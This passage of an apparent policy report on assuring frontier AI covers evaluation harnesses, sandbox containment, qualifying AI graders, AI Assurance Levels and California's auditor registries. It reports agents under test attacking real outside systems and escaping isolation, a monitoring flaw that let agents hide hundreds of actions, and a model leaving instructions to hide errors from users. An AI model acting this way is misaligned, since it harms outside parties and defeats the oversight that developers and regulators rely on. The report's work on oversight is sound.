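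A reader can make the right comparison only if the report names the harness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, and the settings for the model and the grader. It also asks them to label each run as a trial, a tuning run or a final test, which makes it harder to present the best of many attempts as the only one. Astra's results show that a report should also state how much the model reasoned and what it could remember between steps. The report should include the limit on the agent's computing too, since AISI found that raising the usual limit changes how capable the agent appears.

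*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) presents a format that could hold most of this information. It replaces a bare score with a path of up to five levels: a family of tests, a composite index if there is one, the individual test, the part of the test, and the scoring rule. For instance, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions of a test called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis.

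Each card then shows whether a score comes with the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete its documentation is, who reported it, and whether it can fairly be compared with other scores. Astra's two results would have the same path because they come from the same games and the same scoring rule. But the card flags scores that differ by more than 5% and lists the settings that differ, so a reader would see that the results came from two harnesses, although the headlines gave only one number.

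This works only if people fill in the details of the harness, and they usually fill in few. Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting. For tests of agents, every combination lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a model's results on the same test, developers had on average recorded none of the basic settings and outsiders had recorded 16.6% of them. Of 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation, 94 contained scores that differed by more than 5%.

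The cards don't include a grade and can't show whether an entry is true. Their 5% rule also doesn't account for chance, so it would flag many harmless differences on small test sets. For catastrophic risks, the assessor would have to keep the dangerous tasks and full logs private and let an accreditation body compare them with the card.

### When agents under test reached outside systems

A faulty sandbox can hurt people who have nothing to do with the test. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations. Anthropic, Meta and Google also had misconfigured evaluations.

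OpenAI (2026) reported that a model broke into a real website during an exercise at Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access, and the exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with the website. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same test environment.

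AISI also had an incident that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber test. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Nothing had broken in this case. The sandbox protected AISI's systems, and the agents never tried to leave it. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged this acceptable for weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough.

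AISI published guidance on isolating agents, including over a network, nearly a year before this happened. If a group with that much expertise can get it wrong, a rule that assessors must "use a sandbox" would achieve very little. AISI would have complied with it. A useful containment requirement would have had to demand at least the following:

- Before each batch of runs, someone other than the person who built the environment tries to reach the outside world from inside it. This would have caught Irregular's mistake.
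- Outside connections are closed unless a named person approves each one in writing, and the approval lapses when a more capable model arrives. Assessors can keep local copies of the software that agents usually need.
- Invented targets have names and addresses that can't belong to anyone, such as web addresses ending in ".test".
- A monitor watches the runs as they happen and can stop them. At AISI the activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. The team then stopped everything within an hour.
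- The instructions tell the agent what is out of bounds, and someone confirms that the task has a solution within those bounds. Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions from which they wrongly concluded that it had none.
- The contract sets a deadline for telling the developer and anyone affected. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alarm.

The attack on Hugging Face is the hardest of these cases for any such list, because the agents got past isolation that was supposed to contain them. Live monitoring would have had the best chance of limiting the attack. An accreditation examiner could test an assessor's monitoring by running a harmless program that contacts the examiner's own server and timing how long the assessor takes to notice.

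OpenAI has promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions. This is welcome, but an assessor that works for several developers could have to follow several sets of rules. A common requirement that an accreditation body checks would be simpler and would also cover tests that no developer commissioned.

### AI agents as analysts

Investigators also use AI agents to read the logs afterwards. According to Mother Jones, the Hugging Face investigators acknowledged in their report that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents" and rated the agents well below people in judgment and reliability. They were right to disclose this, and it is hard to see what else they could have done in six days.

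An assessor should treat such an agent as one more tool that can fail. Some of its jobs are easy to check. If it only has to mark whether each transcript contains a break-in, people can mark a sample themselves and compare the results. The sample has to include transcripts that the agent did not flag, because reading only the flagged ones would never reveal the break-ins it missed.

Summaries and explanations are much harder to check. When an agent explains why a group of other agents acted together, there is no known correct answer to compare its explanation with. The explanation can sound confident and be wrong in a way that only someone who reads the original logs would notice. The assessor can require the agent to cite the exact log entries behind each statement, and have a person open every citation that supports a conclusion in the report. These checks still won't reveal anything important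 that the agent left out. A second agent built on another company's model might catch the omission, although two models can miss the same thing. The assessor should state in the report which models read the logs, and which findings people confirmed and which they took from an agent.

### Qualifying a grader

Nobody has time to check every tool this thoroughly. Aviation uses a procedure called tool qualification to decide which tools need such checks. RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards, published it in 2011 as *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (DO-330), alongside DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. A team has to qualify a tool only if the team relies on the tool's output without verifying it.

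Otherwise the scrutiny rises with the harm that an undetected error could do. That depends on how serious a failure of the aircraft software could be, from a nuisance to a crash, and on the tool's role. A tool that writes some of the software can introduce a fault, while a tool that only checks it can at worst miss a fault that is already there. Where a failure could be catastrophic, a tool that writes software needs level 1, the strictest of five levels. A tool that checks it needs only level 5, or level 4 if the team also uses its results to justify skipping other checks.

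The same reasoning applies to an AI grader, as in this example with invented numbers. An assessor sends a model 30,000 requests for help with biological weapons, to check a claim that its safeguards let through fewer than 1 harmful answer in 10,000. An AI grader reads the answers. Its worst error would be to mark a harmful answer as harmless, which could contribute to the release of a dangerous model. It is therefore a checking tool whose failure could be catastrophic, so it belongs at level 5. If the assessor wanted to use a clean result to justify cancelling a test in which human experts attack the safeguards, the grader would belong at level 4.

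To qualify a grader, the assessor first writes down exactly what it has to do. For example, it might have to grade answers in English, using a fixed model, prompt and marking scheme, and miss no more than 5% of the harmful ones. The assessor then tests the grader on answers that experts have judged harmful. If it catches 59 out of 59, the assessor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of harmful answers (0.95^59 is just under 0.05).

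The Network recommends checking an AI grader against human judgements on a representative sample. This works well for finding false alarms, but when harmful answers are rare it is a poor way to find the ones the grader missed. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none, and a grader that labelled every answer harmless would agree with the human readers 99.9% of the time. The assessor therefore has to collect harmful answers deliberately, perhaps from a version of the model without safeguards, and store them securely.

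Suppose the grader misses 5% of harmful answers and finds none in the 30,000 it checks. The result then supports a limit of about 1 in 9,500 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the assessor can make up the difference with another 1,600 requests. But if the requests were in a language in which the grader misses 80% of harmful answers, the same result would support a limit of only 1 in 2,000. The grader's qualification for English would not reveal this problem. Singapore's joint testing exercise found that an AI grader's reliability varied with the language.

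False alarms are a much smaller problem than missed harmful answers. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, people have to read 300 of them, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. Reading the whole set would take 5,000 hours. The assessor can therefore use a grader that flags doubtful answers.

The qualification ends when the grader changes, so an assessor who adopts a new model, prompt or marking scheme has to run the 59 answers again. If another company hosts the grading model, that company may change it without notice, so the assessor should either use an open-weight model that it can keep or repeat the check before and after every assessment.

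Level 5 suits an AI grader because it mostly requires evidence that the tool does its stated job where the user intends to use it, which an assessor can test from the outside. The stricter levels also require evidence of how the makers specified, built and tested the tool. Nobody can supply that evidence for a neural network in the way that aviation expects, which is a good reason to keep the human experts even when a grader finds no problems. A sandbox deserves stricter scrutiny than a grader because its failure can directly harm people outside the assessment, and its makers can provide the evidence because it is ordinary software.

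## Levels of assurance and the assessor's report

Even with a sound method and reliable tools, an assessor sees only part of a company, and readers need to know how much. They can't learn this from the word "audited", because one developer could use it after a nonprofit had queried its public model for three weeks, and another after a team had spent a year reading its training logs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one safety claim in five is false. A quick audit catches 40% of the false claims, a thorough one catches 90%, and neither ever rejects a true claim. If an audit finds nothing wrong, the chance that the claim is false falls from 20% to only about 13% if the audit was quick, but to about 2% if it was thorough.

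### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants state which of two levels of assurance they are giving. For reasonable assurance, as in the yearly audit of a company's accounts, they gather enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. They give a positive opinion, for example that the accounts present the company's finances fairly. For limited assurance, they do less work, much of it asking staff questions and looking for odd figures. They conclude only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the accounts are materially wrong. ISAE 3000 applies the same two levels to subjects other than past accounts.

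Suppose a developer claims that it followed its own procedure for releasing models. For limited assurance, an assessor might read the procedure, interview two managers and report finding no sign of a departure from it. For reasonable assurance, the assessor might pick several releases, compare each approval with the test results available that day, and state that the developer followed the procedure. An assessor who had hardly looked could also truthfully report finding no sign of a departure, so readers of a limited assurance report need to know how much work the assessor did.

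With frontier AI, a finding can also be right about one system but misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens. The auditor may examine a well-behaved public model and miss an internal one with wider permissions. The company may relax a filter or add a tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside software that chains many steps together. The company may protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor checked.

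### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to show how much confidence an audit can support. A safety case, a term used in the table, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
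| Scope | One system and the decisions about it | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | All the company's activities | All activities, including the use of computing hardware |
| Access | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; safety cases; incident records; staff in several departments | Weights, training data and detailed logs; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections of buildings and interviews with staff |
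| Evidence | The auditor's own tests, with company statements largely taken on trust | Mostly direct evidence, including repeats of some company tests | Direct checks of every important part of the safety case, with constant monitoring | Hardware checks and cryptographic records, which several teams verify independently |
| Confidence | Some: no glaring problems | Moderate: several common errors ruled out | The conclusion is highly likely to be true | The conclusion holds even if a well-funded company tries to cheat |
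| Remaining ways to be deceived | Any deliberate concealment; practices that differ from the documents | Secret training runs; problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware suppliers | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

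The levels measure confidence in a conclusion, not the safety of a model, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

AAL-1 is the recommended baseline for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading developers. The leading developers might be defined as companies that, in the past year, had produced a system within three months of the best at the time. AAL-1 is better than self-assessment alone, but it is a low baseline, and Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields would not call it an audit at all. It reveals little about a developer's internal experiments, and the attack on Hugging Face began in one of those.

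AAL-2 needed better ways to protect trade secrets and more standard methods, both of which were expected by the middle of 2026. The higher levels need technology that nobody has yet made work at full scale. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to account for all the developer's computing power and match it to declared work. A developer with 100,000 chips could hide 2,000 of them running full time if the accounts were accurate to within 2%. AAL-3 also needs software that detects drift in a model's behaviour, and cryptographic proof that a training log matches the actual run. AAL-4 adds chips that can prove what they have run, logs that nobody can alter without detection, and destructive tests on sample chips to look for tampering.

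Some of the components exist in early form. The software group OpenMined worked with Anthropic and AISI on a test inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip that lets each side keep its secrets from the other. They have tried it only on small systems not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they were unsure of both.

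Each level of the scale combines access, time, scope and independence, which is a weakness because a real assessment can be strong on one and weak on another. At AAL-3, for instance, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. Accenture's work inside Anthropic therefore can't reach AAL-3 while Anthropic pays for it, however much access Accenture's staff have.

Widening the scope of an evaluation does not always increase confidence in its results. Anka Reuel of Stanford University, who contributed to the AAL paper, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to several agents introduces "a lot more sources of variance". An auditor who examines a whole company may avoid abstraction errors but get a less precise answer than one who studies a single model. A report should therefore state the assurance level and give the margin of error for each result.

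### Two assessments on the scale

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol belongs at AAL-1. OpenAI gave METR the model with and without safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning, which is almost exactly the access listed for that level. METR assessed one model rather than the company, and relied on OpenAI's own benchmark scores for part of its conclusion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a separate assessment of the same model for deception, scheming and sabotage. A second assessment like this covers more risks but doesn't raise the level, because a higher level requires checking how the company works in practice.

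The other assessment is harder to place. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

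The assessors had close to AAL-2 access and based their findings on direct evidence. But an AAL-2 assessment takes months and covers company practices broadly, while this one took three weeks and covered one system, so AAL-1 is the right label for it as a whole. It was still far more informative about OpenAI's monitoring than most AAL-1 work would be. A report could avoid understating such work by stating its access, duration and scope alongside its level.

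### Apollo's four claims

An assessor can also give a separate conclusion on each safety claim instead of one overall verdict. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this approach, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's claims. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside testing in milder terms, defining its purpose as providing additional evidence for claims, without mentioning refutation in that definition.

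Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, the most detailed of the four that the company announced in November, is about subversion. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines subversion as a model working against the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. It sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. The table gives these claims as worded in OpenAI's announcement, with illustrative examples of evidence.

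| Claim | Evidence that could refute it | A reason it might be impossible to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivize subversion | Attempts that misled a monitor earned higher rewards than honest ones | OpenAI withholds the reward records |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | In a repeatable test, the model disables a monitor without being told to | The model recognises nearly every test |
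| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One log shows a clear attempt | Logs are missing for some agents |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A model subverts its controls while its written reasoning looks innocent | Nobody has enough examples of subversion to test detection |

Two of the claims changed meaning between Apollo's post of 1 October and OpenAI's announcement of 16 November. Apollo wrote that subversive reasoning "would be detected", while OpenAI wrote that it would be "detectable". If a monitor can recognise such reasoning but OpenAI runs it on only half of its agents, OpenAI's version is true and Apollo's is false. An assessor should test both versions.

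The second claim also became narrower. Apollo claimed that strong tests suggest the model has no propensity for subversion, whereas OpenAI claims only that the tests do not elicit it. OpenAI's wording is easier to check because it concerns test results. But people who want to know how the model will behave in the future need the broader claim, and a test that finds no subversion supports that claim only if the model did not recognise that it was being tested.

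The definition of subversion matters for incidents like one that OpenAI disclosed and UA.News recounts. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. This involved successors and concealment, but hiding a mistake from a user is different from disabling a developer's controls. Even if Apollo counts the incident as subversion, it would not refute the first claim by itself. Apollo would also have to show that training rewarded the model for leaving the instructions, which is why it needs the reward records.

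One attempt is enough to make the third claim false, so it is the easiest to refute and probably the hardest to establish. The fourth claim affects the other three. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. If the training report comes out first and Apollo later finds that subversive reasoning can go undetected, it will have to revisit any conclusion based on reading that reasoning.

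For each claim, an assessor needs at least three possible conclusions: the evidence supports it, the evidence refutes it, or the assessor could not assess it. Apollo has said its reports will include the questions it couldn't assess. Without the third option, an assessor who received no logs could truthfully write "we found no attempts at subversion", and most readers would take this as good news.

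Accountants make a similar distinction. An auditor gives an adverse opinion if the accounts are seriously and pervasively wrong. An auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or, if the gap is large enough, declines to give one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. That is a fair way to discourage refusals, but the statement "we could not assess this because OpenAI withheld the records" already damages the company, without treating missing evidence as proof that its claim is false.

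### What the report contains and who receives it

Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The scope should list what the auditor left out and explain whether that was because time was short, the material wasn't relevant or access was refused. The report should also contain enough documentation for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps. California's AB 1405 has its own requirements for AI auditors' reports.

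An entry on the third of Apollo's claims might read as follows (all the details are invented):

- **Claim:** models did not attempt subversion during internal use.
- **Scope:** two coding agents, from 1 September to 30 November. Research models are excluded because the company does not keep complete logs of their use.
- **Level:** AAL-2 for the two agents. No assurance for the rest of the company.
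- **Evidence:** 30,000 logs that the assessor drew at random from 4 million, and interviews with nine employees.
- **Conclusion:** the sample contained no recognisable attempts. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 log in 10,000 contains one. The evidence does not establish that there were none.
- **Redactions:** two passages about how the monitor works. Neither affects the conclusion.
- **Valid until:** 28 February, or an earlier change to the agents, their permissions or the monitor.

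A limit of 1 in 10,000 would still allow nearly 400 attempts among the 4 million logs. A press release could summarize this entry as "independent assessors found no subversion", which would be accurate but leave out nearly everything a regulator needs to know.

The company's board and relevant executives should get the full report, and so should regulators in some cases. Including the board matters because it can overrule managers who would prefer to ignore a bad result. Other employees and government bodies might get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary, which the company could write if the auditor attests that it is fair. That attestation is essential because outsiders can't check the summary against the full report.

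### What OpenAI may remove

METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring system, while the public got a broad summary. The two organisations had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Apollo obtained better terms, which thezvi quotes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

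Information from conversations with employees has a stricter rule. Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If those records were missing, Apollo might only be able to report that OpenAI had declined an attestation and that the claim about internal use was weaker as a result. Readers would not learn that the monitor had been off.

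These terms fall short of the "full editorial control" that the AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for. But a report is much more useful when its gaps are marked than when readers can't tell whether it has any.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to want some control. METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's Codex agents might be able to get round their security limits and do anything their users were allowed to do. Publishing a detailed description before the problem was fixed would have helped attackers, and the description could have ended up in the training data of later agents. AI companies also worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to rivals. OpenAI therefore had both researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises.

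Assessors also keep some information secret. Apollo Research restricts sensitive information to as few people as practical because some of its research could be dangerous if misused. It may therefore withhold details that OpenAI would be willing to publish.

The public has an equally good reason to want the details. OpenAI chose which vulnerabilities to fix and reported that it had fixed them, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that it did. Without knowing how the vulnerabilities worked, other experts can't judge how serious they were or whether another company has the same ones.

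Different kinds of secret need different rules. A vulnerability is usually dangerous to publish only until the developer has repaired it, so its redaction could end once the assessor has verified the repair, with a deadline to prevent endless delay. A training method may stay valuable for years, so the assessor could show it in confidence to a regulator or a second assessor, who could confirm that the public conclusion follows from it. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes about redactions to arbitration or, eventually, to a standards body. Apollo's published terms mention neither, so the main check on OpenAI is Apollo's right to explain the damage done by redactions.

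### When a finding expires

Unfavourable findings can go out of date as easily as favourable ones. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it existed on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it, and published their summary on 22 October. By then, OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, and the expanded system might have had new ones.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing assessments according to how fast their subjects change. Slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, would get a thorough review once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the settings of a public service. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and after a material change it would be flagged or downgraded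 until someone had checked again.

For Apollo's four claims, a new reinforcement learning run should reopen the question of what training rewarded, and a new checkpoint should prompt new tests. A change in internal use matters even if the model stays the same. An agent that could only suggest code in September may be able to run it on company servers in October, and a clean record from September is weak evidence of how it will use the new permission. Any change that makes a model's reasoning shorter or harder to read should reopen the claim about detection, as should switching off a monitor, relaxing its threshold, or discovering a method that gets past it.

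Developers change their systems too often for assessors to repeat the whole assessment each time. If a company updates an agent every two weeks and a full assessment takes three, the assessors will always be behind. They can instead rerun only the tests that bear on the affected claim and keep the other results. The report should specify in advance which changes require retesting, because a developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to call every change minor.

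There is no agreement yet on how large a change to a model has to be to require a new assessment. A numerical threshold would help, but it needs a fixed starting point. Suppose a new assessment is due whenever an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by two percentage points. If the developer compared each version with the previous one, ten updates of 1.9 points each would add 19 points without triggering an assessment. Developers should always compare a new version with the one the assessor tested.

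## The registry of assessors, methods and tools

An insurer may read an assurance report six months after it was published. By then the assessor may have lost its accreditation or hired people from the developer, or someone may have found a fault in the grader it used. The report can't show any of this, but the insurer could look it up in a registry, a public list that is kept up to date.

The accreditation bodies UKAS and ANAB already publish directories of the laboratories they accredit, with the scope and current status of each. But each directory covers only one body's clients, and it doesn't show who funds a laboratory, where its testers used to work or any complaints against it. It also has no entries for the methods and software that laboratories share. A registry for catastrophic AI risk would add assessors' conflicts of interest and history, and would link assessors to their methods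 and tools.

California has passed laws that set up part of such a registry, for assessors only.

### Compulsory registration under AB 1405

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The law applies to "covered AI audits", which are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit, even for free, without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

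To register, an auditor files its name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, any accreditations, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It also files a standard operating procedure that lists the standards the auditor applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. That explanation could be the most useful part of the entry, although the law doesn't require the agency to check it.

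The auditor has 90 days to correct its entry after a material change, which is slow for frontier AI. METR and Redwood Research took three weeks to attack OpenAI's monitoring system, so an assessor could start and finish a similar job while its entry still listed an accreditation it had lost.

AB 1405 is stricter about independence than the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 in several respects:

- An auditor may not take a covered audit if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest.
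- It may not evaluate a system or process that it materially designed, built or ran for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody on the audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part.

The rule on job talks covers one of the gaps Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. An earlier draft of AB 1405 also barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law doesn't include that ban, so an auditor could accept a job offer from the client the day after signing the report.

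The auditor must give the client a report with the audit's scope, results, supporting documentation and limitations, including any gaps in the auditor's access. The report must also include an assessment of whether the client followed its own safety protocols, suggested remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate, and a signed statement that the audit complied with the law. The auditor must keep the records for at least ten years. The law does not require anyone to publish the report. Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on reports and independence if they follow their own professional standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

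Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not stop their employees from doing so or punish them for it. The agency may investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

The published entry will contain much less than the agency knows. AB 1405 requires the agency to publish the registration number, the information the auditor filed and a statement that registration is not an endorsement. It doesn't require the agency to publish complaints, past violations or the names of auditors it has removed. Auditors also don't have to file their sources of income, so an entry could leave out support such as the free computing credits METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

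### Voluntary designation under SB 813

SB 813, which Newsom signed on the same day, creates a second, voluntary tier. The agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO) if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a June draft, called IVOs "effectively super-auditors".

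An applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency verify its claims. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it would assess. An IVO may accept payment from that company at market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. The company can therefore still choose and pay its own assessor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did.

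The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider are:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentation in an application, an audit report or a required disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

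An IVO reports to the agency and the legislature once a year, starting at least 12 months after designation, on its standards and methods and on any relevant changes in its governance or funding. These reports would supply some of the history that AB 1405's registry lacks. But SB 813 only requires the agency to publish its requirements and criteria. It doesn't mention a public list of IVOs, and it sets no date for designating the first one.

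CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have had private bodies certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that no longer qualified. A later version would have set up a state commission to write standards. The legislature dropped both ideas, so California will choose the assessors without having written the safety standard they are meant to apply.

### The dates that the governor brought forward

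On 18 September Newsom issued an order, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), that told the agency to finish its preparations sooner.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria, applications and suspension procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Registry, fees and complaints page for auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
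| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Not mentioned |

For 13 months, auditors will be able to register but won't have to. The agency could use this period to find out whether the information auditors file helps buyers.

The order also called for recommendations on stronger laws by 16 November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the agency published them that day, but they are not binding without legislation. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names four outside experts who advised on the recommendations, including Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed licensed private regulators in 2023. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that IVOs would need a licence that the state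 can revoke if legislators adopt the recommendations. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

### Whether a covered audit reaches catastrophic risk

Neither law's operative text mentions catastrophic risk. An audit is covered only if it examines controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so whether an audit of catastrophic risk is covered depends mostly on what SB 53 requires of frontier developers. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also report to the state on assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, according to the California Legislature's digest.

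Nobody has tested the definition in court, and the agency can clarify it by regulation. On a plain reading, it would apply to familiar kinds of work roughly as follows:

| Work | Covered audit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a developer followed its published framework | Almost certainly | SB 53 requires the developer to follow it |
| Attacking a developer's monitoring of its AI agents | Possibly | It depends on whether the framework promises the monitoring |
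| Measuring a new model's skill at cyberattacks | Probably not | The test examines the model, not the company's controls |
| Finding out whether training rewarded subversion | Probably not | State law doesn't clearly require any control against it |

A developer could therefore influence which audits the law covers by how it words its framework. If it promises to monitor every agent, an outside check of the monitoring looks like a covered audit. If it promises only "appropriate measures", the same check may fall outside the law, and an unregistered assessor with a conflict of interest could do it.

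The June draft of SB 813 would have reduced this problem because its definition also included any assessment against an "advanced safety standard", whether or not state law required the controls being assessed. That part of the definition was later removed, along with the commission that was supposed to write the standards.

The voluntary tier fits catastrophic risk better, since the state designates IVOs for their skill in assessing risk, but its wording is also awkward. A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes designation as a tier on top of registration, and SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of auditor that conducts covered audits. But the law also says an IVO need not audit compliance with state law in order to register. The agency could reasonably read this as admitting an organisation like METR, which mostly tests models. The designation criteria also refer to a system or model "in operation",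 which may not include one still in training, and much of the work by OpenAI's embedded assessors concerns training.

The agency could settle most of this by stating that tests count as covered audits if a developer relies on them to comply with its SB 53 framework. It would then need to make registration quick, because a slow process would give a virologist who joins one assessment for two weeks a good reason to refuse.

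### FedRAMP's list of assessors

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. A cloud company that wants federal customers usually hires an independent assessor to check its security. The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation accredits these assessors under ISO/IEC 17020 and extra FedRAMP rules. An assessor may not examine a system it helped prepare.

FedRAMP's public Marketplace lists assessors alongside cloud services, so a buyer can look up who assessed a service or which other services an assessor has worked on. FedRAMP can withdraw recognition from an assessor whose work is poor, or require it to improve. An AI registry should also link assessors to their work, so that outsiders can notice when an assessor has never reported a serious problem or gets most of its work from a single developer.

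Since March 2025, FedRAMP has been rebuilding its process as FedRAMP 20x. It wants cloud companies to supply more automated, up-to-date evidence and fewer long documents that describe a system on a single day. AI developers change their systems at least as often as cloud companies do, so a registry that stored only yearly certificates would have the same problem FedRAMP is now trying to fix. Cloud companies still choose and pay their assessors under FedRAMP, so that conflict of interest remains.

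### NIST's list of cryptographic modules

Governments need to know that the encryption software and hardware they use work properly. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run a programme that validates these products, which are called cryptographic modules. An accredited laboratory tests a specific version of a module, and the programme reviews the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate, which is normally valid for five years.

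The programme keeps certificates on record after they stop being current, and marks each one as active, historical or revoked. Agencies can buy a module with an active certificate for new systems. A historical module has expired or no longer meets current rules, so agencies should not buy it for new systems, but they may keep using it in existing ones. They can no longer rely on a revoked certificate at all. These categories would help people reading old AI assessments distinguish a test that was retired from one that never worked.

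The programme is now moving away from an older standard, FIPS 140-2. It set 21 September 2026 as the last day on which certificates under that standard could remain active. After that, they were due to become historical, even for modules with no known faults. An AI registry could similarly retire a whole generation of tests when models became too capable for them.

Companies have often waited more than a year for a certificate, and the programme has issued shorter interim certificates to reduce the backlog. An AI registry could have the same problem. If it received 60 applications a year and could review only 40, then 40 applicants would be waiting after two years. The last of them would wait another year, and some AI tests would be out of date before the registry approved them.

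Delay can also make people less safe. A certificate covers one version of a module, so when the maker fixes a security flaw, customers may have to choose between a certified version with the flaw and a fixed version without a certificate. An AI registry should let assessors install urgent fixes at once, mark the new version as provisional and review it afterwards.

### The OECD's list of chemical tests

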